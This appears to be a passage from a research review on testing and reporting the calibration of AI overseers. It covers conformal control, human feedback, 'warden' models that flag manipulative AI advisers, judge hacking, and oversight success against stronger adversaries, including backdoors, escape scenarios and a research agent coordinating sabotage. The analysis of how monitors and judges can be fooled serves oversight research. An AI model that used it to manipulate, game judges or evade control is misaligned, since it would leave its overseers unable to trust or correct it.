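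In exchange, the method needs an accurate report of every outcome and a fallback that never causes a loss. It tolerates delays and random errors in the reports, but not an agent that systematically misleads the reviewer. If reviewers miss half of the unacceptable outcomes and the target is 10%, the method will hold the reported rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%.

A long-run average also protects poorly against a rare disaster, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. Caution falls after every acceptable outcome, and in the software experiment it could fall to zero, at which point the overseers' scores have no effect. An agent that behaved well for long enough would therefore face almost no restraint when it did something harmful.

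### Feedback for human judges

People can become better calibrated by seeing how their confidence compares with their results. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one experiment, each of 241 participants worked normally, had to explain why their answers might be wrong, placed small bets on their answers, or first made 20 practice predictions with feedback. The feedback showed the right answer each time, then a reliability diagram of the person's record.

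Explaining why the answer might be wrong, practising with feedback, and betting all improved accuracy. The first two also reduced calibration error, but betting did not do so reliably. People found the explanations more demanding than the other methods. The participants who got no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explanation and feedback groups did.

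In another experiment, 117 people made predictions with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Those who had received feedback were better calibrated and more accurate, and they rejected fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. But they accepted its wrong suggestions about as often as the others. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because only the feedback group made 20 extra predictions.

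Feedback also made people more likely to side with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. That helped when the AI's confidence was high on right answers and low on wrong ones, but when the reverse was true, people who had received feedback made more errors than those who hadn't. An advocate that sounds sure of a false claim could exploit this habit, so training people to trust confidence is risky unless the advocate's confidence is reliable.

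By contrast, feedback reduced the AI's influence on people's confidence in Li, Yang and colleagues' later study. Neither study included an AI that was trying to mislead participants.

### Warnings from another model

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a way to protect people from an AI that was trying to mislead them. Each of 120 people made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal. For some participants, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it suspected manipulation. The warden couldn't block the first AI's messages or read its private reasoning.

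People made the decision the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions but only 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, then by these figures a warden is worthwhile only if more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. In simulations with language models in place of people, the warden prevented fewer manipulations and did more harm in honest conversations, which raises the threshold to about 40%.

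A warden less capable than the adversary can still help. In the simulations, adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. This is encouraging for overseers weaker than the systems they supervise. But these adversaries had not trained against the warden, and a model rewarded for getting past it might learn to manipulate people without triggering a warning.

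The experiment measured people's decisions, but not whether their confidence matched their accuracy. A warning could rightly make someone less sure of a false claim, or it could make them more sure of a mistaken rejection. Wachowiak and colleagues found that people trusted the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average, so they could be persuaded by its mistakes too.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in what they need and in how they respond to a new kind of argument.

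| Remedy | Known answers | Honest second model | People's time | When the advocate changes tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge or probe | Many, for training | No | Labelling | May need retraining |
| Recalibration | About 16 to 100 per domain | No | Labelling | Needs new labels |
| *Trust or Escalate* | About 500 human judgments | No | Labelling, then deciding deferred cases | Guarantee no longer applies |
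| Conformal control | The outcome of every decision | No | Checking outcomes | Long-run rate still holds |
| Feedback for people | About 20 per person | No | A practice session | Not tested |
| Warden | None during use | Yes | Reading warnings | Not tested |

If outcomes eventually become known, as they do when software fails or an investment loses money, conformal control offers the strongest protection against a changing adversary. Recalibration takes far fewer resources and may be enough when the advocate's behaviour is stable. Random audits would show whether that behaviour remains stable and supply new labels if it doesn't.

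If nobody can establish the right answer even afterwards, a developer can still use a warden or an opposing advocate. Both depend on a second model that doesn't share the first model's mistakes or goals.

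## How should overseer calibration be tested and reported as a safety metric?

An overseer's confident verdicts take effect without review, so a safety test should measure how often those verdicts are wrong after the overseer has heard persuasive arguments. The test should also measure how many cases the overseer decides rather than defers, because an overseer that defers every case makes no confident mistakes.

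### A test in six steps

The following design is a synthesis. Its steps come from separate studies, none of which combines all six.

The evaluator first chooses tasks that have known answers but that the judge can't reliably solve alone. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved about two-thirds of the mathematics problems on its own. The questions also need to be clear. In an earlier study, they read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a reasoning error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. But in six of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous. Experts should remove such questions before the test, since removing only the ones the judge got wrong would inflate its score.

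Next, the judge gives a verdict and a confidence before the arguments and again afterwards, as Carro and colleagues' participants did. The judge should state this confidence as a probability. A comparison group should answer twice with no argument in between, because Tran found that merely repeating a question can change a model's stated confidence. The evaluator should also fix the number of rounds or record confidence after each one. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round.

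The third step is to vary the advocates' skill, the share of deceptive cases and the protocol. Khan and colleagues made advocates more persuasive by choosing the best of 16 drafts. Honest advocates' skill matters too. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest side could have made better use of the story. Most consultancy experiments make half of the defended answers false, but deception may be much rarer in real use. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they audit is fine. A test with half the answers false could therefore overstate how alert overseers will be in real use.

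If the judge can investigate the work, some test cases should include a confident verdict from another party. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that one plainly worded cue overturned many correct verdicts by every investigating judge it tested, on all five datasets. More capable judges were no safer, and the proprietary ones changed more verdicts when they investigated more.

In the fourth step, the evaluator keeps some styles of argument out of the data used to train the judge or correct its confidence, then tests the judge on them. Afrin and Shihab held out subject areas in the same way. Testing on new questions alone isn't enough, because an advocate can learn tricks that work on many questions. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models to win a judge's approval, then tested them on 200 held-out problems. One judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, with no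 detectable gain in accuracy. The test should therefore include at least one advocate trained against the judge.

The evaluator also fixes the deferral threshold before seeing the results, as Afrin and Shihab did. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily pick a threshold that looks good by chance. In Carro and colleagues' data, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, and raising the threshold to 85 increased that only to 75%, which is weak evidence that the higher threshold is better.

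The evaluator should report the worst condition alongside the average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended assigned statements, so their results describe average performance, not performance on the claims an adversary could steer towards. Results can also differ sharply between models. Elasky and colleagues found that debate failed to help in two of their five pairings, and they advise developers to check whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge on the cases the developers expect.

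### How many verdicts does the test need?

Suppose the requirement is that verdicts with at least 95% confidence are wrong at most 5% of the time. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance that n independent verdicts would all be right is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% assurance, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The evaluator needs 59 confident verdicts with no errors. Allowing one or two errors raises the number of verdicts needed but gives a good judge a better chance of passing.

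| Errors allowed | Confident verdicts needed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |

The evaluator has to choose a row in advance. Someone who plans for 59 verdicts, sees one error and extends the test to 93 raises the chance that a judge with a 5% error rate passes from at most 5% to 7.5%.

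Only confident verdicts count towards these totals. A judge who reports at least 95% confidence in a fifth of cases would need about 620 cases in each condition to produce 124 confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, to detect a medium-sized effect. A group of 20 couldn't establish a 5% error limit even if every verdict were confident and right.

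The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent and the answer key is correct. Fifty-nine verdicts on six questions are much weaker evidence, since one misleading question can fool many people. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect judge has a 70% chance of at least one apparent error in 59 verdicts.

Much stricter limits quickly become impractical to verify. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 of a judge's confident verdicts are wrong would take about 30,000 confident verdicts without an error.

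The next table uses invented results to show why an average isn't enough. A judge heard 1,000 cases in each of four conditions and kept 300 each time. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate.

| Condition | Wrong verdicts among those kept | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, familiar styles | 2 of 300 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Debate, new styles | 4 of 300 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
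| Consultancy, one draft | 8 of 300 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Consultancy, best of 16 drafts | 32 of 300 | 10.7% | 14% |
| All four together | 46 of 1,200 | 3.8% | 4.9% |

The combined result meets the 5% requirement, but the error rate is more than twice the limit when the consultant can choose among 16 drafts. Requiring a pass in every condition would detect this problem, but it would also fail more good judges. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time has an 87% chance of passing the 124-verdict test once and a 58% chance of passing it in all four conditions.

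### What would other measures miss?

Judge accuracy averages over all verdicts, so it can stay the same while confident verdicts become less reliable. It can also be high without real oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge that believes whatever answer an AI chooses to argue for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so this judge would be very accurate without checking anything.

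They propose the agent score difference instead, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

Agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability it assigns to the false answer after an AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. For a judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

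Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the AIs arguing had calculators. Debate had the largest difference. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without hearing any arguments.

The agent score difference shows whether training would reward honesty, but it can't show whether a judge is overconfident. Suppose a coin flip decides which answer the AI defends. A judge that gives the defended answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false averages 0.7, although the answer is true only half the time. Another judge, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, averages the correct 0.5. Both judges have an agent score difference of about 0.29.

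Calibration, by contrast, can miss a judge's failure to tell true answers from false ones. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its agent score difference is zero. Varying the share of false answers would also expose this judge, because its confidence would stay at 90% as its accuracy changed.

Engels and colleagues measure how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model. They had models play four games against each other and gave each model separate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, as an overseer and as an adversary. They then related these ratings to a general measure of capability. The overseer's chance of winning is

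1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 Elo points ahead in general capability if developers could use a chain of increasingly capable overseers.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the deceiver in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
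| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, but a judge could succeed half the time by guessing. The success rate also doesn't measure the overseer's confidence. An overseer that is right 52% of the time would refer almost every case to a human if it reported 52% confidence, but if it reported 95%, its verdicts would be accepted even though nearly half were wrong. Still, Engels and colleagues' approach shows how oversight changes as the capability gap grows, which a single calibration test does not. An evaluator could combine the two by plotting the error rate of confident verdicts against that gap.

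### Where would the metric fit in a safety case?

A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company trains the agent through debate and runs it in a data centre with no outside connection. The case has four main claims: the agent has learned to debate well, good debating means its answers are mostly correct, its error rate stays low during use, and the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

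A calibration test would mainly support the second claim, which depends on good human judgments. Random mistakes should average out over training, so the company has to show that systematic errors are limited, both in people's judgments and in those of the model that imitates them and decides most of the debates. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence about the people, and the same trials could record confidence. But calibration alone wouldn't establish the claim. A judge who is right on 70% of the verdicts they give at 70% confidence is calibrated, but if the wrong 30% all favour one kind of false claim, training will reinforce that kind of claim.

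Confidence could instead help the company decide which questions to leave out. In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues suggested that if people judge some questions better than others, knowing which ones they can't judge confidently may be enough. That works only if people's confidence is still informative after they have heard the arguments.

Buhl and colleagues also ask what level of systematic error is "low enough". The answer depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in total. If its errors are independent, an error rate of 1% gives it about a 0.3% chance of making at least 20 errors, while a rate of 2% gives it a 53% chance. These probabilities don't apply if the agent can coordinate its errors.

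Repeated checks have the same weakness. In the sketch, the company uses the agent's final paper only if the judge finds it sound in several debates in a row. If the judge had an independent 10% chance of missing a false paper in each debate, the judge would miss only one false paper in 100,000 across five debates. But if the same argument fools the judge every time, five debates are no better than one.

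AISI also asks in its agenda whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to raters' less confident judgments, or to less well-calibrated raters. A developer who did this would need to measure calibration under argument, because a rater who is well calibrated on plain questions may become overconfident after hearing a persuasive case.

Even reliable individual judgments can add up to an overconfident safety assessment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could happen when AI agents do safety research, even if none of them tries to sabotage it. Training for human approval concentrates the agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them, and the agents' findings may share hidden assumptions.

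Overseers can become overconfident when they treat evidence that shares an assumption as independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a new model is safe, and each of ten papers doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability that the model is safe rises to 99.9%. If they all rest on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it rises only to 67%. A test of overseers should therefore include sets of related evidence as well as single claims. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for AI agents, which measures how well the agents predict correlated events.

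A result would also go out of date, since a judge can become less reliable as a model trains against it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for focusing on justifying a finished system instead of managing its risks throughout its life. Developers should therefore repeat the test during training and whenever the judge, the advocate or the tasks change.

### What if nobody knows the right answers?

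The main objection to the metric is that evaluators can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, but oversight matters most on questions nobody can yet answer. AISI's agenda assumes that the quality of each output is knowable in theory, but an evaluator needs to know it in practice. Afrin and Shihab prove that no correction can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labels or further assumptions, and this limit applies here too.

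One reply is to use tasks that resemble the hard cases but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can settle and non-experts can't, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the AI's training data ends. Such tests would be much closer to real oversight than science-fiction stories, but questions that experts have settled may differ from those they can't. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can't directly measure whether performance carries over to a task they can't evaluate. Failures may also be hard to predict from results on familiar tasks. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

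Some calibration checks work without knowing which answers are right. Prasad and Nguyen showed that debaters were overconfident without having to judge who won, because two opponents' chances of winning must add up to 100%. A similar check works for judges. If a coin flip decides which of two answers a consultant defends, and exactly one is right, half of the defended answers will be right on average. A calibrated judge's probabilities for the defended answers should therefore average about 50%. An average of 70% would show that the judge trusts consultants too much.

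These checks can expose some miscalibrated judges, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge could average 50% by being far too sure of some false answers and far too doubtful of some true ones, and a judge who always says 50% would also pass. A panel of AI judges can't simply replace the answer key either. When Prasad and Nguyen tried one, its members all agreed on only 38% of debates, and the study's main findings didn't rely on its verdicts.

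If confident errors stay rare as the gap between judge and advocate widens on questions with known answers, evaluators could also extrapolate that they may stay rare somewhat beyond the tested range. But Engels and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their model assumes that skill at each game rises in a straight line between two plateaus, and they tested deception by instructing models to deceive. A model trained to deceive its overseer might not follow the same trend.

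The objection is weaker when the metric is used to reject overseers. If a judge is often confidently wrong about questions people can check, a developer has no good reason to trust its confidence on questions they can't. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, so the developer should also limit the harm that undetected errors could do, as Buhl and colleagues do by isolating their research agent. But they expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be confined to settings where a few errors are harmless.
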